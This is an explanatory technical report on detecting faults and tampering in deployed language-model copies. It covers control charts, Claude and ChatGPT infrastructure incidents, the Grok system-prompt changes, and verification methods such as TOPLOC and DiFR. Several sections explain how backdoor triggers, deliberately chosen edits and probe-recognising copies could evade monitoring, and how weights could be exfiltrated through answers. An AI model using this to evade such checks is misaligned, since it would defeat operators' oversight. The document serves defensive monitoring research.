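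Once a fault is confirmed, engineers also need to know when it began, so that they can look for a cause and work out which users it affected. The CUSUM's estimate, the day after it was last at zero, can easily be wrong by several days. In the invented 11-day example used to introduce the CUSUM, the evidence adds up to 5.2 for a fault that began on day 2, 5.0 for day 3, 4.2 for day 5 and 2.5 for day 6. The data are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if the fault began on day 2 as if it began on day 3, the true date, but about 15 times as likely as if it began on day 6. The operator should search the maintenance records from day 1 to day 5, and earlier if there are data.

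Fresh probes can also improve the estimate of when the error rate changed. They give a better estimate of the new rate, which the operator can use to recalculate how strongly the old results support each possible starting day.

### The search for another Shipman

Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner (GP), murdered more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Police caught him only after he forged a victim's will. The public inquiry that followed paid for a study of whether routine monitoring of deaths could have exposed him. The study is a rare historical test of whether monitoring can find one deviant among many similar units.

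Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* (2003) describes how researchers at Imperial College London matched deaths in the national register from 1993 to 1999 to the patient lists of GPs in five health authorities, including Shipman's. The researchers warned that the data would have to improve before a system for monitoring GPs could work.

Shipman's death rate did stand out, but so did those of other doctors, and later investigations looked into at least seven of them. *An investigation into general practitioners associated with high patient mortality* (Mohammed, Rathbone and colleagues, 2004) examined two in the West Midlands, and *Investigation into GPs with high patient mortality* (Kendall, Old and Billett, 2004) examined several more. Both papers attributed the excess deaths to a "nursing home effect", meaning that these doctors looked after unusually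 many nursing-home residents, who are more likely to die than other patients.

The monitoring flagged the murderer along with at least seven doctors whose patients were frailer. A higher limit or a bound on the FDR would not have solved this problem, because these doctors' patients really did die at a higher rate, and more years of data would only have strengthened the evidence. The mistake was to compare doctors as if their patients were alike. Comparing copies on live traffic risks the same mistake. Giving every copy the same probe prompts avoids it, which is not possible with doctors and their patients.

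The test was also easier than real monitoring would have been, since the researchers knew whom they hoped to find. Real data can also have gaps. A later pilot in Northern Ireland excluded a quarter of practices from its main analysis because their data were incomplete, so that analysis would have missed a murderer working in any of them. For the same reason, an operator should treat a copy that fails to answer its probes as possibly anomalous instead of excluding it for missing data.

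The approach has since worked on a larger scale in hospitals. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the Imperial College group has run CUSUM charts on 122 diagnoses and procedures at all of England's non-specialist acute hospital trusts since 2007. The system soon helped trigger the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which exposed severe failings in emergency care. Someone assesses each alert before the hospital gets a letter. The national regulator also hears of every alert and can investigate, according to Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*.

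## A fault in part of a fleet: Claude in August and September 2025

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse while most users got normal ones. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims for the same quality on all of them. Each fault affected a particular group of servers or requests rather than one copy, so a control chart could have revealed it only if it plotted that group separately.

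| Fault | Began | Models | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Corrupted output on TPU servers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet 4) |
| Compiler bug in token selection | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

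Anthropic's account gives both starting dates for the third fault.

### Short requests on the wrong servers

On 5 August, Anthropic's router began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming one-million-token context window. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) At first, 0.8% of requests went to those servers. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests there, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

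About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, someone who sends 45 has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual share was much higher at the end of August, while sticky routing concentrated the bad answers on fewer people. Customers who reached Claude through other companies were largely unaffected. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

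The simplest chart for this fault tracks routing rather than response quality. If the log records the length of each request and the type of server that answered it, an operator can plot the share of requests that were short but went to long-context servers. That share should be close to zero when the router works, so 0.8% would stand out at once.

The operator needs both labels, request length and server type. Most requests are presumably short, so a chart of short requests alone dilutes the fault almost as much as the fleet average does. A rise in errors on a chart of long-context servers alone could mean that the long requests had become harder. Probes sent straight to those servers might reveal poor answers to short prompts, but they would miss the fault itself because they bypass the router, where it occurred.

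### How averaging hides a partial fault

Anthropic published no quality scores, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the effect. Suppose that the error rate rises from 5% to 15% on the 0.8% of requests that go astray. The fleet's average error rate then rises by

$$0.008 \times (15\% - 5\%) = 0.08 \text{ percentage points}$$

With an average of one million questions between false alarms, the delay bound $\log\gamma/D$ gives about 2 million questions to detect a rise from 5% to 5.08%. The bound is unrealistic for such a small shift, as it was for the rise to 5.1%. The closer approximation for CUSUM charts gives about 210,000 questions.

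| What the chart covers | Error rate after the fault | Questions, by the bound | Questions, closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, 0.8% of requests affected | 5.08% | 2 million | 210,000 |
| Whole fleet, 16% affected | 6.6% | 5,600 | 2,700 |
| Only questions that reach the affected path | 15% | 200 | 140 |

An operator who sends 475 questions a day to the whole fleet would need more than 14 months to detect the fault from the average, but only about seven hours if all the questions went to the affected path.

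That assumes the operator knows where to look. But labels help even when the router assigns questions at random. About 0.8% of them land on the affected path, so it receives 140 after 17,500 questions in total, a twelfth of the number needed to detect the fault from the fleet average. Splitting the questions among charts by label causes no extra false alarms, because each question goes on only one chart. If each chart gives one false alarm per million of its own questions, all the charts together give one per million questions overall.

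At 475 questions a day, reaching 17,500 still takes 37 days. To catch the fault in the 24 days before the load-balancing change made it worse, the operator would need about 730 labelled questions a day, or nearly 9,000 a day without labels.

### Corrupted output on one type of chip

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to the TPU servers behind its own API. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some programs Claude wrote contained obvious syntax errors.

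The first public notice covered only part of this. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4.1 had problems for 56.5 hours, until early on 28 August. In the notice, Anthropic blamed a new version of the serving software, which it had rolled back for Opus 4.1 and was rolling back for Opus 4. The corruption continued in Sonnet 4 until 2 September, five days longer. A chart that combined all the models on TPUs might have revealed the connection sooner.

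Comparing each copy only with peers on the same type of chip would have missed this fault, because the wrong setting went to the TPU servers as a group and a corrupted server would have looked like the others. The operator also has to compare the chip types with each other, after subtracting each type's normal level.

How quickly an operator can detect a fault depends heavily on what they measure. Suppose a healthy server puts a stray foreign character into 1 in 100,000 of its English answers, and a corrupted one into 1 in 1,000. The operator could raise an alarm whenever two such answers occur within 10,000. This rule would give a false alarm about once in a million answers and catch the fault after about 2,000 on average. A rise of the same size in an ordinary error rate, from 5% to 5.1%, takes about 160,000 questions to detect.

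But an operator has to think of counting stray characters first, and Anthropic added tests for them to its deployment process only after the incident. A more general check is to have a reference copy on another type of chip calculate how likely each token in a sample of answers was. The reference copy would give a very low probability to a Thai word in an English sentence and to most syntax errors, so the operator wouldn't need to guess the symptom. This requires a second pass through the model for every answer in the sample.

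### A compiler bug that came and went

The third fault dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model calculated probabilities with 16 bits per number, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, set some steps to run with 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then rank different tokens first, and the most probable one was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround.

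On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed code that fixed the disagreement, and removed the workaround as no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. Leaving out a few unlikely tokens should do no harm, but with certain batch sizes and model configurations the method returned completely wrong results.

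The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Fixed probe prompts can easily miss a fault like this. If an operator sends 10,000 probes at four in the morning and the bug appears only at a batch size that occurs in busy hours, all 10,000 will pass. Operators should therefore run probes alongside live traffic at all hours and log the batch size each time. A chart labelled by batch size can then reveal this kind of partial fault.

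Adding a check inside the program that the leading token is still on the list might have made the bug disappear. Anthropic found that the bug's behaviour changed with the operations before and after it, and with whether debugging tools were on. Probes that look like ordinary requests avoid this problem because they leave the program unchanged.

A chart comparing TPUs with other chips would have had another problem in late August, because two faults were active on TPUs at once. Fixing one would have reduced the difference without removing it, so an operator who stopped looking after the first repair could have missed the second fault. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, records an incomplete repair. On 9 September it listed two problems as resolved, and on 12 September it added that the second had also affected Opus 3.

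Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. It also switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has its engineers make spot checks, and gives the change to a small "canary" group first. The company says its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In the invented example, if Claude recovered from nine mistakes in ten, the error rate on the affected path would rise from 5% to only 6%. Detecting that would take about 6,000 questions on that path instead of 140.

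Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation only late in the month. It had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

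The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised better tools for investigating user feedback. The continuous checks are the most relevant to the routing fault, because a test before release can't detect a load-balancing change made weeks later.

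InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent absence of unit tests, which are automatic checks of small pieces of code. He objected that Anthropic's answer was simply to use more evaluations. He has a point about the compiler bug, which a test comparing the approximate method with an exact one at many batch sizes could have found without any statistics. InfoQ also quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility of three hardware platforms justified the drawbacks for development speed and customers.

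### What closer monitoring costs

The right labels are much easier to choose after reading the postmortem. In early August, an operator might just as reasonably have grouped requests by country, language or type of customer, and the affected requests would have stayed diluted among unaffected ones.

Even if an operator records everything, small faults are hard to find because there are so many combinations to test. Suppose an operator labels each question by three chip types, two request lengths, two server types, five software versions and six ranges of batch size, which makes 360 combinations. Testing each with 140 questions takes about 50,000 questions, which is practical but finds only faults as large as the invented 10-point rise. To find a rise from 5% to 6%, each combination needs about 6,000 questions, or more than 2 million in total. The operator could instead keep a separate chart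 for each value of each label, 18 in all, but those charts could miss a fault that lies in a combination of labels, as the routing fault did.

A record of recent changes is probably the best label to start with, because the operator can use it without guessing what the fault is. Anthropic traced the two TPU faults, and the worsening of the routing fault, to particular changes with known dates. If every request's log entry listed the recent changes that had reached its server and router, the operator could compare requests with and without each change.

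Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protected users' privacy, but it also kept engineers from seeing the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. Probe prompts contain no user's text, and a chip type or batch size reveals little about any user, so charts of this sort can raise an alarm without anyone reading users' conversations. Engineers may still need to read real answers to work out what went wrong.

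### Other incidents

ChatGPT had a partial fault of this kind before Claude did. OpenAI (2024) explains that on 20 February 2024 an optimisation produced wrong results on certain GPU configurations. The model produced slightly wrong numbers for its tokens, so its answers made no sense.

OpenAI later compared hardware types to find a much subtler fault in Codex, its programming assistant. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation, which began with user complaints, although the team saw no immediate sign of a problem in its own use or its headline metrics. The team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and modelled how the share of users who kept using Codex depended on hardware, software version, time of day and other factors.

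Some older hardware did slightly worse in the evaluations, and user data gave this some support, so the team removed that hardware from the fleet. Tibo gives no figures for the difference, but grouping by hardware exposed a weakness that the overall metrics had not revealed. The investigation also found a software bug that made Codex switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The symptom resembles Claude's stray characters but had a different cause, so counting such answers could detect both problems without identifying the fault behind either.

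Anthropic had further trouble in the spring of 2026, after its promise of continuous evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code and related products:

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used a lower default level of reasoning effort.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
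- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction in the system prompt, meant to shorten the answers, made its programming worse.

The servers and models were unaffected, so comparing copies would have found nothing. As in 2025, the problems together looked like a vague general decline, because each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time. At first, neither evaluations nor use by Anthropic's staff reproduced them. An ordinary probe would miss the second fault, because it opens a new session and so never goes through an idle hour. A broader set of evaluations eventually found a 3% drop from the change in the system prompt, but Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to identify and fix the problems.

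Public monitoring can be noisy too. In a Hacker News discussion of a site that tracks Claude Code's performance, a member of the Claude Code team said that a fault introduced on 26 January 2026 lasted until 28 January. It is unclear from the discussion whether the site detected it. A co-author of SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, said that the site seemed to run only 50 tasks once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. If half the attempts succeed and each is independent, the success rate measured over 50 attempts has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Running 300 tasks five times gives 1,500 attempts and reduces the standard deviation to 1.3 points.

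Continuous checks are more developed for speed than for quality. OpenAI describes a system in which an alert about slower performance automatically prompts an AI agent to investigate. In just over three months, the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the cause in over 600. Speed is much easier to monitor because a server can time every request without knowing the right answer or reading the user's text.

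## Detecting tampering with a single copy

The faults in Claude and ChatGPT were accidents, but someone can also alter a copy on purpose by editing its weights, its system prompt or the program that runs it. Control charts can sometimes reveal tampering, but they protect against it less well than against accidental faults. An accidental fault arises in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring the copy, so a varied set of probe prompts has a fair chance of triggering it. Someone who tampers with a copy may know what the operator measures and choose a change that doesn't affect those measurements.

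Published detection rates are therefore less informative about tampering than about accidents. If a test detects 60% of a varied collection of changes, an operator can expect it to catch about 60% of similar accidents, but it may catch nothing if someone has picked a change from the other 40%. Zhu and colleagues set a suitably hard standard for their rank-based test by aiming to detect a broad class of substitutions, including those where the share of altered answers varies from prompt to prompt.

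Some people who alter a system don't try to hide it, and a control chart can catch a careless change just as it would catch a fault.

### What a chart needs in order to work

The argument that a chart will detect tampering has four premises:

1. The change alters the copy's outputs.
2. It alters the outputs that the operator measures.
3. It does so often enough to stand out from chance variation.
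4. The readings are genuine.

People usually tamper with a model to change what its users get, so its outputs usually change. But someone who secretly copies users' conversations from a server doesn't change any outputs, so a chart of outputs can't detect it.

The choice of probes determines whether tampering affects the measured outputs. A copy altered to recommend a certain brand of vitamins may have the same error rate on mathematics problems as before. A measurement that responds to almost any change in the calculation, such as log probability tracking, is more likely to detect the alteration.

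Readings can be wrong by accident, as when a router sends a probe to the wrong copy. But someone who tampers with a copy could also alter its reports, so it is safer to collect the raw answers and score them on a separate machine than to let each copy report its own error rate. A copy that can recognise probe prompts can also weaken any test that relies on them.

### Behaviour that appears only on rare inputs

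The frequency premise is the easiest to check with arithmetic. Suppose an altered copy misbehaves on a fraction $q$ of inputs and answers the rest normally. The chance that $n$ random inputs all miss the behaviour is $(1-q)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the operator needs

$$(1-q)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-q)$ is about $-q$ when $q$ is small.

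| Inputs affected | Random inputs needed | Time at 475 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 17 years |

For a miss probability of $\delta$ instead of 5%, the number of inputs needed is $\ln(1/\delta)/q$, so a 99% chance of detection in the last row takes about 4.6 million inputs. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking models that run on other people's computers, uses a sample-size formula of the same form.

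These figures assume new random inputs every day. If the operator repeats the same 475 prompts, and the behaviour depends only on the input, the chance that any of them triggers a one-in-a-million behaviour stays at about 0.05% however long monitoring lasts. The operator therefore needs new prompts to search for rare behaviour, although fixed prompts are good for detecting small shifts.

Money isn't the main obstacle. *DiFR* puts the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. At $3 per million tokens and 200 tokens per answer, three million answers would cost about $1,800. Testing 100 copies would cost about $180,000 in total, and the operator would have to repeat the test to catch later tampering.

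Recognising the behaviour when it appears is harder. Three million answers from the altered copy would contain about three bad ones. If a judge model wrongly flags one normal answer in 1,000, it would also flag about 3,000 normal answers, and somebody would have to find the three bad ones among them.

The rule of $3/q$ also assumes that a healthy copy never does the same thing, so that one clear case is enough. If the altered copy merely gives wrong answers, which healthy copies also do 5% of the time, the operator has to detect a rise in the average. For a rise of $q$ to equal three standard deviations, the number of questions has to be

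$$n = \frac{9 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{q^2}$$

which is about 430 billion for one in a million. The delay bound for control charts has the same inverse-square form for small shifts.

Finally, $q$ is the chance that one of the operator's inputs triggers the behaviour. A person who installs a backdoor can choose the trigger. Suppose it is one particular sequence of five tokens from the Llama 3 vocabulary of 128,256. The chance that five random tokens match it is about one in $3.5 \times 10^{25}$, so no practical amount of random testing would find it.

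If none of $n$ random inputs shows a behaviour, the operator can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than $3/n$ of such inputs. At 475 fresh prompts a day, a day without the behaviour rules out only rates above about one in 160, and a year without it rules out rates above about one in 58,000.

### When an edit disturbs other outputs

A sensitive probe may reveal an altered copy without triggering the behaviour. Ordinary training adjusts nearly all of a model's weights, and every answer depends on those weights, so teaching a model something new about one subject tends to change its log probabilities on everything else. Chauvin and colleagues detected a single step of ordinary training with the one-letter prompt "x", which they chose arbitrarily and which was unrelated to the conversations they used for training.

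Their work on border inputs, the prompts on which a model has two equally likely first tokens, explains when this should happen. They treat an edit as a small step of size $\epsilon$ in a direction $h$, where $h$ lists how much each weight moves relative to the others. The output probabilities then move by roughly $\epsilon J h$, where the matrix $J$ contains the sensitivity of each probability to each weight. How easily a test can detect the edit depends on

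$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = h^{T} J^{T} F^{-1} J\, h$$

where $F$ describes the noise from random sampling. If $Jh$ is zero for some prompt, the edit has no effect on that prompt's output, at least to a first approximation.

Chauvin and colleagues proved that a tie between tokens reveals almost every small edit at temperatures near zero. An edit goes undetected if it changes the scores of all the tied tokens by exactly the same amount, because the tie remains. An edit in a random direction has zero probability of doing this.

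That is more reassuring about faults than about tampering, because a person doesn't choose an edit at random. Five border inputs, each with two tied tokens, impose only five conditions on an edit, and a model has billions of weights, so many edits satisfy all five. Finding one on purpose would presumably require knowing the inputs, which is a good reason to keep them secret and replace them regularly. The TinyChange benchmark can't be used to measure how much protection that gives, because none of its altered models was made to change one behaviour while preserving the rest.

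Some edits naturally affect only some inputs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so a change to the others doesn't affect it. A change to the serving program can affect even fewer inputs. If somebody adds a rule that replaces the answer whenever a request names a certain company, all other requests go through the same calculation, and their log probabilities don't change.

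At the other extreme, a changed system prompt affects the model's calculation for every request, whatever its topic, because the model reads the prompt before each one.

### Grok's system prompt in 2025

The best-known cases of unauthorised changes to a deployed model involved system prompts. In 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, explained three incidents on the social network X. It attributed two to people who had bypassed its procedures and one to a faulty update.

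In February 2025, users noticed that Grok 3's search instructions told it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation (The Decoder, 2025). Users could find the instruction because xAI lets them read Grok's system prompts. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who thought the change would help had made it without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). xAI reversed it after users complained.

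On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to users' posts. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorised modification, made at about 3:15 that morning to the prompt of Grok's response bot on X, directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. Newsday attributes the change to an employee, while VentureBeat finds xAI's statement vague about who was responsible.

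If xAI's account is right, the July incident was not tampering. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as saying that an update late on 7 July accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points instead to a change xAI published over the 4 July weekend, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On that reading, some of the behaviour resulted from a deliberate decision. A chart could show that Grok had changed, but not which explanation was correct.

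In all three incidents, the prompt apparently applied to the whole service, so comparing copies with each other would have shown no difference. Only a comparison over time or with a fixed reference could have revealed a shift common to all copies.

The probes would also have had to go through the bot on X, because xAI traced the May change to that bot's prompt. Probes sent to the company's API would probably have missed it. Detection also has to be fast, and under the alarm rule that Chauvin and colleagues used in the field, a change has to move the log probabilities by about 1.5 on average to trigger an alarm within 16 hours.

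A system prompt allows a much simpler check than a control chart. The prompt is short, so a program can compare it with the approved version every minute. This would have caught the February and May changes at once, as long as the person making the change couldn't also edit the approved version. The July incident shows that the program should compare the final text that reaches the model, because another part of the system may add something to the prompt even when the approved file is correct.

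### Signed weights and attested hardware

An operator can check the weights in a similar way. A plain checksum shows that a file matches a recorded number, but a person who can replace the file may also be able to replace the number. To guard against this, the publisher can add a digital signature by signing the checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one weight in the stored file invalidates the signature, even if the change affects only one answer in a billion. The operator can therefore check that file without relying on any of the premises about outputs.

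The publisher's signature may not cover the file that the copies run, because publishers typically release full-precision weights and somebody else compresses them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines whether a verifier can check the compressed version by compressing the original again and comparing the results. Different software set-ups produce slightly different files from the same original, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences.

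The researchers made tampered files by moving a share of the compressed weights up or down by one step, at random positions. They set an alarm limit just high enough to accept the legitimate differences between five pairs of set-ups. This limit caught every tampered file with at least 0.2% of its weights altered, or about 2.2 million of the test model's 1.1 billion compressed weights. Smaller edits can go undetected because they fall within the legitimate differences, and accepting more set-ups leaves more room for them. Since the edits were random, the experiment doesn't show what a person could achieve with two million deliberately chosen edits. An operator who compresses the model can avoid the problem by signing the compressed file immediately and having every copy verify that signature.

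A signature covers the file on disk, but not what the machine does with it. Hardware attestation extends the check to the software that a machine loads. The processor contains a secret key that software can't read. As the machine starts, it computes a checksum of each program it loads, and the processor signs the list of checksums. A separate machine compares them with the checksums of the approved versions. The operator can also include checksums of the weights and the system prompt.

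Attestation helps show that the readings are genuine, because it ties them to a particular machine running particular software. It can also reveal a program that copies users' conversations, which measuring outputs would not, if the program was present when the machine listed its software. But it describes what the machine loaded, so it can miss later changes in memory. It also doesn't detect bugs in approved software or a worn-out chip that calculates wrongly. It would have missed the compiler bug in Claude, because Anthropic had deployed that code itself. Statistical monitoring is still needed to find faults like these.

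### Replaying answers on a trusted machine

An operator can also check whether the stated model would have produced an answer that a copy gave to a real user. A trusted machine can do this faster than the copy wrote the answer, because it already has the whole text and can process all the tokens in one pass instead of generating them one at a time.

Measuring the same answers that users receive supports the premise that the change reaches the measured outputs. If altered weights disturb the calculation on every request, every audited answer also contains some evidence of tampering, even when the harmful behaviour is extremely rare.

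*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal numbers, called activations. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 activations per token, and storing them all would take 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens. TOPLOC instead keeps the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. It records their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes.

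The trusted machine recalculates the activations and compares them. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a string of digits. TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents match. Across different chips and software, answers from the unaltered model and prompt never had more than 28 mismatched exponents. When Ong and colleagues secretly added an instruction to the prompt, at least 67 exponents differed, even when the instruction was just a short one to praise tacos. When they swapped in a different model, at least 125 differed. The same check should catch changes like those to Grok, as long as the trusted machine uses the approved system prompt.

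TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but it could still make them in practice. The main comparison of chips used 400 prompts on each of three models. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 1,200 answers is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.25%. At that rate, an operator who audits 100 answers a day from one copy would get a false alarm about every four days. Ong and colleagues also chose their limits after looking at the errors in these experiments, so new data might give worse results. They say that minor changes to a prompt and slight further training, which a careful tamperer might make, are significantly harder to detect.

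Comparing activations can show that the stated model produces these activations when it reads the text, but not that the model wrote the text. The activations can still match if somebody has tampered with the step that selects tokens.

The version of *DiFR* that uses a shared random seed covers that step. Many serving programs select a token by adding a random number $g_i$ to the score $\ell_i$ of each candidate and taking the highest total:

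$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

With the same seed, the trusted machine gets the same random numbers and should select the same token. If the copy chose token $t$ and the trusted machine prefers $\hat t$, the size of the disagreement is

$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_t$$

Rounding differences can swap two candidates whose totals are nearly equal, which gives a small $\delta$, but a large $\delta$ is hard to explain by rounding. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The operator caps extreme values of $\delta$, averages over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

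The number of tokens needed to detect a change depends on its size. In the tests, 300 tokens were enough to separate a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detecting compression of the model's working memory usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A misconfigured copy can still choose the same token as the original more than 95% of the time, so each token provides little evidence.

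Mixing chip types made the test less sensitive. For one of the three models, the smallest changes became hard to detect when honest answers came from two types of chip, and became detectable again when the copy and the trusted machine used the same type. An operator should therefore replay each answer on the same type of chip as the copy that wrote it. If that isn't possible, comparing activations gives more evidence per token. *DiFR*'s activation check detected compressed working memory across different chips using 7.25 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 32 for the same accuracy.

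*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies inference checks to a compromised server that smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in its answers. The answers could look normal to users and to a judge model, but a shared seed leaves the server very little freedom to choose each token.

The amount of computing needed for replay depends on how many answers the operator checks. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on computers its organisers didn't control, used TOPLOC to verify those computers' work and reports checks up to 100 times faster than the original generation. *DiFR* reports three to five times the throughput of generation, so replaying every answer would add 20% to 33% to the computing bill.

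INTELLECT-2 also describes checking a random sample of answers, so that the computers can't know in advance which ones will be checked. Suppose an operator replays 1% of the answers from a copy that handles 10,000 requests a day. If the tampering is visible in every answer, the sample has a 95% chance of including an altered answer within 300 requests, or about 43 minutes. If the tampering changes only one answer in a million, as a rule in the serving program might, reaching a 95% chance takes 300 million requests, or 82 years. Replaying every answer would reduce this to 300 days.

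The router should record the answers and choose which to replay. If the copy did this, the operator would be relying on it for an honest record of what it told users. The trusted machine also needs protection, since a person who controls it can make any copy pass the check.

### Proofs that need no replay

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted machine. The copy sends a mathematical proof that its output came from a particular set of weights, and anyone can verify the proof without rerunning the model or seeing the weights. This is the strongest support for assuming the readings are genuine, because a copy without the right weights can't practically produce a valid proof. The proof still can't reveal changes to anything it doesn't cover, such as the system prompt.

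The published times are far too long for ordinary use. *DiFR* cites a system from 2025 that takes about 2,646 seconds per token to prove the output of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, or about six days for a 200-token answer. Another system, zkLLM, needs 986 seconds for one stage and 803 for another on a 13-billion-weight model. Ong and colleagues call the second stage validation, whereas *DiFR* calls it proving. Both papers quote the same extrapolation to a 2,000-token answer, which is about 23 days for the first stage and 18 for the second. Ong and colleagues add that most such methods restrict which operations a model can use and don't work with the fast serving software that operators rely on.

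At 2,646 seconds per token, a copy of a small model could prove its answer to a one-token probe in 44 minutes, so occasional proofs are conceivable. But an operator who already has the weights can replay the same probe in a fraction of a second, and gains little from a method designed to keep the weights secret.
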